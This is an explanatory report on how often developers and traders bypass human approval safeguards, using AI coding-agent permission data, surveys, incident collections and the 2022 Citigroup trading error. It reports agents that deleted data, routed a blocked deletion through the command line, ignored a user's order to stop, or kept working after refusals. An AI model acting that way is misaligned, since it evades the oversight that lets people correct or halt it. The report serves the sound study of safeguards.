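# Do developers bypass human-in-the-loop safeguards to gain speed? Evidence from payments, trading and other automated systems

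## What is a human-in-the-loop safeguard, and what counts as bypassing one?

A human-in-the-loop safeguard is a step at which an automated action waits for a person to approve, change or refuse it. Banks put such steps before large payments, and trading firms put them before unusually large orders. Makers of AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, put them before commands that could destroy files. The person is there both to prevent unintended harm and to authorise consequential acts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person had the first role, to autonomous weapons, where the person had the second, and to machine learning, where people's answers also served to train the system.

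Waiting for human review takes time, so the people who build, run or use these systems have an obvious motive to bypass it. It is harder to tell whether that motive explains what they do, and the answer depends largely on what counts as bypassing.

### From proposal to action

Suppose a company's accounting software pays its suppliers. It prepares a transfer of £40,000 to a supplier whose account number changed last week. The software checks the transfer against the company's rules: payments under £1,000 go out at once, payments to a blocked account never go out, and anything else needs a finance manager's approval. The £40,000 transfer is therefore held for the manager, who sees the amount, the payee and the account number, and can approve, correct or refuse it. The instruction reaches the bank only after the manager approves or corrects it.

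AI agents follow the same sequence. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes a model that first proposes an action, such as writing a file or querying a database. The toolkit checks the proposal against a policy the developer wrote. If the policy requires review, the toolkit saves the agent's state and halts. A person then approves, edits or rejects the action, and the agent resumes.

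*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends handling an agent's actions in three stages. Rules first forbid some actions outright, then other rules let low-risk actions through, and a person reviews whatever remains. The framework sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. The second stage matters because no person reviews the actions it lets through. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, checks "ask" rules before "allow" rules. It applies the user's "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", so a broad "ask" rule still produces a permission prompt (a request for approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file) even when a narrower "allow" rule also fits.

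A system can have a person watching it and still lack this kind of safeguard. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the human in the loop a "gate" because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. A human "on the loop" is a "switch", able to stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the £40,000 went out automatically after an hour unless the manager objected, the manager could veto the payment but would not have to approve it, so the money would still go out if the manager was at lunch. An older scale of automation levels places these two arrangements next to each other, although, as Baum and Laux point out, the person's role differs in kind between them.

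Under this definition, a compulsory sign-off is still a gate no matter how routine it becomes. The person signing off has a place in the causal chain but may lack the information, capacity or authority to use it. A company can therefore genuinely have a human in the loop and get no judgement from them.

### Soft blocks and hard blocks

Safeguards also differ in who can overrule them. A soft block is a warning that the person who receives it can override, while a hard block is a limit they cannot override. Both terms appear in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the British bank supervisor fined Citigroup's London trading firm over controls that had let a mistaken order through in 2022. The notice distinguishes the two by whether an individual trader can override the block.

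The distinction between soft and hard stops is slightly different in medicine. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, a soft stop usually requires the user only to acknowledge the alert, while a hard stop may still be overridden after a significant step, such as a call to a pharmacist. Whether a stop is hard therefore depends on who faces it. A finance director may be able to lift a finance manager's hard limit in a minute, and a study that counts only the manager's clicks will miss the director's.

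### Six ways past the check

Bypass means any way in which an action proceeds without the judgement the safeguard was meant to obtain, whether or not the rules allow it. In the company with the £40,000 transfer, it could take these forms:

- Disabling the check: an administrator switches off approvals for the last week of the quarter.
- Approving in batches: the manager selects sixty waiting transfers and releases them with one click.
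- Standing permission, which is one approval that covers a whole class of future actions: the manager ticks "always pay this supplier".
- Using a path that lacks the check: a clerk types the transfer into the bank's own website, where the company's rules do not apply.
- Loosening the threshold: the finance director raises the limit from £1,000 to £50,000, and the transfer no longer stops.
- Nominal approval, which is approval given without examining what is approved: the manager clicks "yes" and never looks at the account number.

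Most of these have happened with coding agents. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its delete protection so that it could clear away duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 77 of the reports, the restrictions covered the agent's built-in tools for reading, writing and deleting files but not the command line, so an agent blocked from an action in the built-in tools could still do it from the command line. The design made this bypass possible even if no person intended it.

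Standing permissions vary widely in how much they allow. A Claude Code user who meets a prompt can answer "yes", "no", or "yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that type, and for shell commands the last answer also covers future sessions in the same project. Users can also write such rules by hand. Anthropic explains that a rule for "git log" commands lets the agent only read a project's history, while a rule for all "git" commands covers everything the version-control program can do. Standing permissions still involve some control. Baum and Laux treat limits that people set in advance and revise with experience as a different kind of control, in which someone has judged the class of actions but nobody judges each one.

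Batching is also a borderline case. By default, LangChain's toolkit gathers all the actions that need review in one turn into a single request, but still requires a separate decision on each. Whether this amounts to bypass depends on whether the reviewer checks each action or looks only once at the whole batch. LangChain now advises developers of new agents to pause for each action separately. Its documentation also describes a fault that fits none of the six forms. Developers can write a condition that determines which actions pause, and the software evaluates it again when the agent resumes. If the result has changed, the action may run even though the reviewer rejected it.

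Nominal approval is the hardest form to identify because it leaves the same record as a considered approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote their own rules for an agent in advance. Under those rules, the agent took 148 actions that went beyond what the task required, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. These approvals broke no rule, because the participants' "ask" rules left the decision to them. They also don't prove that anyone approved without reading, since a person can read carefully and still judge badly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

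Some prompts make it nearly impossible to examine the action, even for a developer who reads every word. Zhong and colleagues attribute 31 of their reports partly to uninformative requests, such as a prompt that asks to run a setup script but shows only the script's name and none of its code.

### Who bypasses, and with whose permission

Three people may be responsible: the developer who configures the system, the operator who runs it, and the end user who answers the prompts. In the payments example, these are the software vendor, the finance department and the manager. With coding agents, one person often fills all three roles by installing the agent, writing its rules and clicking the buttons. The roles can also be split in unexpected ways. If a team stores its Claude Code permission settings with its shared code, a new colleague inherits permissions for actions they were never asked about.

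People can bypass a safeguard with or without permission. Anthropic supplies a setting that turns off every permission prompt, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "unsafe in most situations". Anthropic's documentation restricts the setting to isolated environments, such as a virtual machine where the agent can do no damage, and administrators can forbid it altogether. Using the setting may therefore be approved in a disposable virtual machine, go against Anthropic's advice on an ordinary laptop, or break company rules at a firm that has forbidden it. All three are bypass as defined above, but only the last is disobedience, and it is a much stronger sign that someone badly wanted to remove the approval step.

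Regulators can also place the duty on the firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a firm's order-entry systems to have the controls needed to block manual input errors, so a missing or overly generous limit is the firm's failure as well as the trader's.

### Three measures of a safeguard

The override rate is the share of warnings that people dismiss in order to proceed, or the share of permission prompts that they approve. The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. The third measure is the resulting harm. Override rates are the easiest to collect because software can record every click. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know which actions were dangerous, so they must either plant dangerous actions or have experts review real actions afterward.

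The override rate means little without the other two. Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 prompts, 5 of them for dangerous actions, and rejects 30. The approval rate is 97% whether the 30 rejections include all 5 dangerous actions or none of them.

| What the reviewer rejects | Approval rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 dangerous prompts and 25 harmless ones | 97% | 5 | 100% |
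| 30 prompts at random | 97% | 0.15 on average | 3% on average |
| 30 harmless prompts | 97% | 0 | 0% |
| The 5 dangerous prompts only | 99.5% | 5 | 100% |

The random reviewer would let all five dangerous actions through about 86% of the time. The perfect reviewer in the bottom row approves more than the other three do. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is inattentive, unless the reviewer approves everything and so stops nothing.

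Hospital data show the same thing with real cases. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The alerts appeared as text before the doctor confirmed the order and required no answer. Doctors overrode 355 of them (92.9%), but only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, and the reviewers judged 340 of the overrides justified. Doctors heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts (46%) and missed the other 15. That detection rate comes from a small number of cases, in a sample that the researchers drew from frequently overridden alerts, and their agreement on whether a doctor had responded correctly was only fair.

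Even the override rate depended on how Park and colleagues defined it. The computer log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded. When they counted an alert as overridden if the patient received the identical prescription again within 48 hours, only 27 alerts were left that had not been overridden. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 hospital studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A 90% override rate could therefore reflect either sound judgement or alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings because there are many and most prove unimportant.

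The detection rate gives a missed deletion of a scratch file the same weight as a missed deletion of a customer database. If researchers calculate it from prompts alone, it also leaves out every action that a standing permission allowed without a prompt. Researchers therefore need to measure harm too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures for approval, detection and harm. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, most of them probably for safe commands. Of 1,053 paid testers who each encountered one planted dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where an automatic classifier checked the actions.

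Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the classifier the default. They come from three different groups (ordinary users, testers with no project of their own at stake, and sessions already under suspicion), so multiplying them into one overall risk would be a mistake. But the 13.6% is informative in a way the 97% is not, because ordinary users could have produced the same 97% while catching every dangerous command they met.

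### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Much of what the public knows about bypass comes from reports of things going wrong. In the collection by Zhong and colleagues, 80 of the 290 reports (28%) involved actions that the user had allowed to run without prompts. Because the reports omit uneventful sessions, they cannot show whether working without prompts is dangerous, or how dangerous it is.

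The 290 reports are consistent with very different levels of risk, even if we assume that the 80 were sessions without prompts, the other 210 were sessions with them, and users report both equally often. If a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, working without them would be about as risky as working with them. If only 5% did, it would be roughly seven times as risky, and if 60% did, it would be about a quarter as risky.

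Unequal reporting adds to the problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report, how widely they use a system, and how much harm each use causes. An incident database gives only a lower bound on harm, and databases that draw on the news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The undercount can be large. *Incident reporting systems*, a study of two hospital divisions, cites an earlier comparison in which the reporting system contained only 15% of the incidents that researchers found by reading patients' charts.

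In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report incidents to a system run by the space agency, NASA, and funded by the aviation regulator, the FAA. The FAA cautions that these reports should not generally be used to establish distributions or trends, though they may be very effective for identifying hazards. The same caution applies to reports of bypassed safeguards. A single well-documented case can prove that people can bypass a check and show how doing so led to damage, but not how many people do it. Enforcement orders have the same limitation, because regulators write them about firms where something has already gone wrong.

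## How often do software developers skip the approvals their AI coding agents ask for?

Makers of coding agents can log every permission prompt and answer, so the evidence includes usage figures as well as incident reports. Besides the 97% approval rate, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with no permission prompts. It is harder to establish whether developers read what they approved, and the most direct evidence is one experiment, which Anthropic funded.

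### When a coding agent asks

When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, a language model chooses a first step, such as searching the project for the test. The program around the model, which engineers call a harness, carries out the step and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. The agent may open a dozen files, edit two, run the test, install a missing package and run the test again. A session can go through hundreds of these rounds. The agent usually needs no permission to read a file, but it may have to ask the developer before editing one or running a command.

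Which steps produce a prompt depends on the product. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six major agents in 2026. For the agents' built-in file tools, they found these defaults:

| Agent | Files inside the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
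| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses |

Shell commands go through separate filters, which ranged from about 150 default rules in Claude Code to none in Cursor. An approval rate from one product therefore doesn't apply to another. If a product asks about more harmless actions, its users will approve a larger share of prompts even if they are equally careful.

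Developers have several ways to see fewer prompts. They can give standing permission for a type of command. They can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where it acts freely, and answer prompts only when it needs to reach outside. They can let a second AI model check each action and decide whether to allow it, which Anthropic calls auto mode and OpenAI calls Auto-review. Or they can turn off the checks altogether, which Anthropic calls bypass mode and OpenAI calls Full Access. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. Anthropic's figures below are from before that change, when Claude Code users had to choose one of these options to see fewer prompts.

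### Anthropic's usage data, February to August 2026

The earliest figures come from a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic released in February. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), new users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users go from approving each step, and rarely needing to stop the agent, to letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

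Watching an agent run and interrupting it when necessary may be a sensible way to work, but it is a weaker safeguard than approving each step. The developer sees a deletion after it happens, if at all, rather than before.

Auto-approval may have risen for reasons other than growing trust in the agent. Anthropic cautions, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code required manual approval of each action by default, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it. The rise may also partly reflect selection, because people who dislike working without prompts may have stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions.

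Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. The growing use of standing permissions should, if anything, have lowered the rate, because they remove the prompts that people always approve and leave the more doubtful ones. But Anthropic doesn't break down either figure by type of command. The agent was also running on newer models by August, so users may have rejected fewer commands because it proposed fewer bad ones.

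In the August data, Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, 13 times the rejection rate for individual permissions. So users don't approve everything the agent shows them. But part of the gap probably arises because users have more reason to disagree with a plan's approach than with a request to run the project's tests, which has only one sensible answer. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a better one.

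By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a short Python program can delete files too. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they refer to all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one. If they refer only to rule-writers, about 24% of all users wrote such a rule.

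Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines users who turned off every check with users who turned off the prompt for one harmless command. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, better measures how often developers skip approvals entirely. But some of those sessions presumably ran in disposable environments, where Anthropic's documentation says bypass mode should be used.

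### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

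The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the model behind auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also states that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
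| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people added almost nothing to what the classifier caught. The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and together with the people it stopped 89.6%, or 943. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, people refused only 6, about 5%.

Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits what researchers know about attention to repeated warnings, but the evidence would be firmer if Anthropic had said how it decided when each tester saw the planted command. If testers who clicked through quickly reached 50 prompts more often than those who read slowly, some of the drop would reflect which testers remained,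 not declining attention. Many real sessions may also end well before the fiftieth prompt. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code usage logs and GitHub data, the median session lasted one minute and 95% lasted eight minutes or less. But a developer may run many sessions in a day, and there is no reason to think that boredom with prompts disappears with each new session.

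With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Whether it applies to developers at work is less certain, because the study could be biased in either direction. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in the study environment was worth protecting. A developer has much more reason to stop at a command that would erase a customer database. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and each was certain to meet a dangerous command. If such commands are rarer in ordinary work, developers have even less reason to expect one.

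The testers' expertise also matters, because someone who doesn't know what a command does may read it carefully and approve it anyway. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text of its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart. The software developer Simon Willison, who reproduced the chart in a blog post the next day, accepted that constant confirmation makes people careless. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

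Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether 14% of people read every prompt and the rest read none, or whether everyone reads about one prompt in seven. A company could look for the careful people and give them the dangerous work only in the first case, because in the second everyone is equally careful.

The result was very different in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where one group of participants approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6% of those. The most common lapse looked minor: 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68%. These participants did not work in software, and the actions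 concerned email, travel and shopping. Unlike developers using coding agents, they also had only 18 decisions to make, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse.

The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people working through a long series of technical prompts miss most of the dangerous ones, but poor evidence of how developers behave when the agent is connected to a live system they are responsible for. Anthropic made a related distinction in March, when it described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

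### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and that came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, which a company's customers depend on. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level.

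These data are observational. Users chose their own mode, and their choice may well depend on how dangerous the work is. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use Claude Code. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews other people's code. These are customer stories on Anthropic's own website, so they are unlikely to be typical. But if many users behave like Kunsman, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause severe harm, and they would look worse even if manual approval were safer.

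The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. The data do show that serious harm got through in sessions under manual approval, either because someone approved the action or because a standing permission covered it.

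### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI found the same behaviour, although it was promoting a product similar to auto mode, which Anthropic was making the case for. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that frustrated users of OpenAI's agent Codex switch to Full Access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands without fully understanding them. In OpenAI's internal traffic, they found "a sizable minority" who allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed the agent to launch another copy of Codex with its checks off.

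They give no percentage for any of this, and OpenAI's staff are not typical developers, but an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions shows how often manual approval would interrupt people. Of those actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone, but with an AI reviewer in place, only 3 did.

Public settings files offer a view that doesn't depend on either company. UpGuard (2026), a security firm, collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. It counted how many of them let the agent do various things without asking:

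| Standing permission | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Download from or upload to any web address | 21.3% |
| Publish code changes to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Open a new shell and run anything | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained any rule forbidding an action. UpGuard suggests that Claude Code itself proposed many of the broad permissions. When a user keeps approving similar commands, the agent offers to add a rule, which has to be broader than the command that prompted it. A developer who approves one download may end up permitting all downloads.

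Developers normally keep these files out of public projects, so the sample leans toward people who didn't bother to or who saw no harm in publishing them. Many of the projects may be personal ones where a mistake would do little harm. The files also show what the agent was allowed to do, not what it did. Still, about one file in five allows deletion without a prompt, even though developers say they take special care over deletion.

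*Let the Agent Do It?* includes a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. For requests in general, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers suggest more care than the 13.6% figure does, but people are poor judges of their own attention. Another reason to doubt the answers is that 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, while only 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

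In interviews for the same study, one practitioner said that reviewing each request "kind of defeats the point of being faster" because it means clicking something every ten seconds. Another said they often approve requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. The researchers recruited largely through social media and discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast, so the sample may not represent developers in general.

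Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. Skipping approvals therefore doesn't appear to be a sign of general carelessness. These developers may think of the code as the product and the commands as just a means of producing it. But commands need review too, because they can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

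Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Learning about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless, and the survey can't rule out that people who approve freely run into more problems. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with other safeguards. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unreviewed approvals than the rest for six of the seven kinds of action.

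However, developers who inspect the line-by-line record of code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without reading them, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a record gives people something concrete to check.

*Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them. The study concerned finished code rather than permission prompts, but a dangerous command also produces no visible failure until it runs. One of 12 regular generative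 AI users interviewed before the experiment described paying little attention to the agent's steps as long as the result worked.

Jellyfish Research also measured the share of time a person was actively involved in each stretch of agent work. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest 0.1% of stretches, compared with 9% of ordinary stretches. Some of the difference comes from the method, because Jellyfish ends a stretch when the user steps in, so a stretch can only become long if the user stays away. The figures also measure presence rather than approval, and a person who is present can still click without reading.

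### When agents destroyed data

The Cursor user who lost 90% of a project had disabled the agent's delete protection beforehand. In another report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a command with misplaced quotation marks erased an entire drive. They also cite this report as an example of an agent using the command line to get around a block on its built-in deletion tool. In that case the developer had left the protection on, but it did not cover the command line.

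*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes the third incident, which involved an email account rather than code. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She wanted an approval step and believed she had one, but she had only instructed the model to ask, and nothing in the software enforced that instruction.

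Only the first of the three fits the pattern of a developer who removes approvals and then suffers for it. In the wider collection, Zhong and colleagues judged that the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports and the model to 168, with many reports in both groups, compared with 80 that involved automatic approval. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a production database, but its published summary does not give the approval settings in either case.

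Approval prompts sometimes work. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, which normally holds the Windows operating system. This practitioner usually asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. But when the same practitioner once refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued the task, so there was no way to tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

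## What happened when trading staff could override or lift their firms' limits?

Researchers have studied coding agents through surveys, usage figures and an experiment. There is less evidence of that kind on trading, but when a firm's limits fail badly, regulators can make it hand over its records and explain who did what. The resulting enforcement orders reconstruct single mistakes almost minute by minute, and some record what the people involved believed they were doing.

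### Limits on an order before it reaches the market

A pre-trade control is a check in one of the programs that an order to buy or sell shares passes through between the trader's screen and the exchange. It compares the order's price, size or value with a limit, and either lets the order through, warns the trader (a soft block) or stops the order (a hard block). A circuit breaker applies to the flow of orders rather than to a single order. For example, if a firm's computers send messages to an exchange faster than a set rate, the breaker stops them until someone at the firm lifts the breaker. Exchanges also have circuit breakers that pause trading for everyone, but the ones in the cases below belonged to the firms.

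When a coding agent proposes an action, a developer checks it. On a trading desk, a program may instead check an order that a person has typed and send any warning back to that person. They have just decided that the order is right, so they are badly placed to notice a mistake in it.

The main US requirement is rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in November 2010, six months after a "flash crash" in which computer trading briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off share values. Brokers were letting customers trade directly on exchanges under the brokers' own identifiers, and in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) the SEC expressed concern that some brokers were not controlling the risks. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a broker with market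 access must establish, document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage those risks. Its systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, or whose price or size suggests a mistake.

A warning that the trader can ignore doesn't meet that requirement. In *Market Access Controls*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticised firms for using soft blocks that gave warnings but did not stop orders above a threshold. It also reminded firms that they must keep direct and exclusive control of their limits even when they use a vendor's software.

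The European counterpart is RTS 6, a technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm. It is part of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, and Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU. Firms must have pre-trade limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages they send. They must also monitor their trading in real time, be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and assess their own compliance each year. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader who entered the order cannot override the block alone.

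### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup's London trading firm received a request to sell futures on a world share index. A trader set out to sell $58m of European shares to offset part of the resulting risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in markets, later investigated what followed and fined the firm a total of £61.6m.

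The trader could normally have worked out the list of shares in a spreadsheet tool, but it was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the trade directly into the order system. The form had separate fields for the dollar value of the trade and the number of units of the index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444bn.

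The trader did check the size before going on, but looked at only one field on the screen. That field normally displayed the basket's value at a reference price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system substituted a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

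At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the 711 concerned hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. The box had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader clicked the first without scrolling down.

The most important warning, that the basket had exceeded a soft limit of $100m on its total value, was at the bottom of the list. Scrolling down to it would have helped less than one might expect, because market data was missing and the warning showed only that the system could not find the value. But most of the soft warnings were for single share orders that exceeded $50m or 30% of a normal day's trading in the stock. The whole hedge was supposed to be $58m across hundreds of stocks, so a careful look at a few of those warnings should have been enough to show that something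 was wrong.

A second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed 291 remaining orders worth about $196bn in total. The trader clicked "OK". The bad layout of the first box can't explain this click, because the second box was short and correctly gave a total more than 3,000 times the intended one. The orders began reaching Citigroup's trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most about 40 seconds on both boxes, while reading the first box's 711 lines at one per second would have taken nearly 12 minutes.

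The FCA traced what happened to the $444bn:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Released by the trader's two clicks | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected on arrival because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163bn |
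| Still able to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

By the time the trader cancelled, the algorithm had sold $1.4bn of shares. The sales could have been far larger if it had not been designed to spread the orders over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48m.

Automatic checks stopped about $418bn, or 94% of the basket, but nobody at Citigroup stopped any of it for the first 14 minutes, although several people had the chance. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other desks and checking the news to find out why it was falling. A second monitoring team used a system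 that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed about the problem at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

The trader found the mistake by accident at 09:07, when they opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly and saw a large and growing bet against European shares. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders, and the last order stopped at 09:10:30.

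### The limits Citigroup lacked or had loosened

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, but Citigroup had never extended it to London. On the day of the incident, the New York limit was $4bn, less than a hundredth of the value of the London basket. The FCA concluded that this limit alone would have prevented the whole incident, and Citigroup added it in London eleven days after the incident. The FCA's notice does not explain why this took nine years. A missing limit is hard to classify as bypass, because nobody in London had to get around it.

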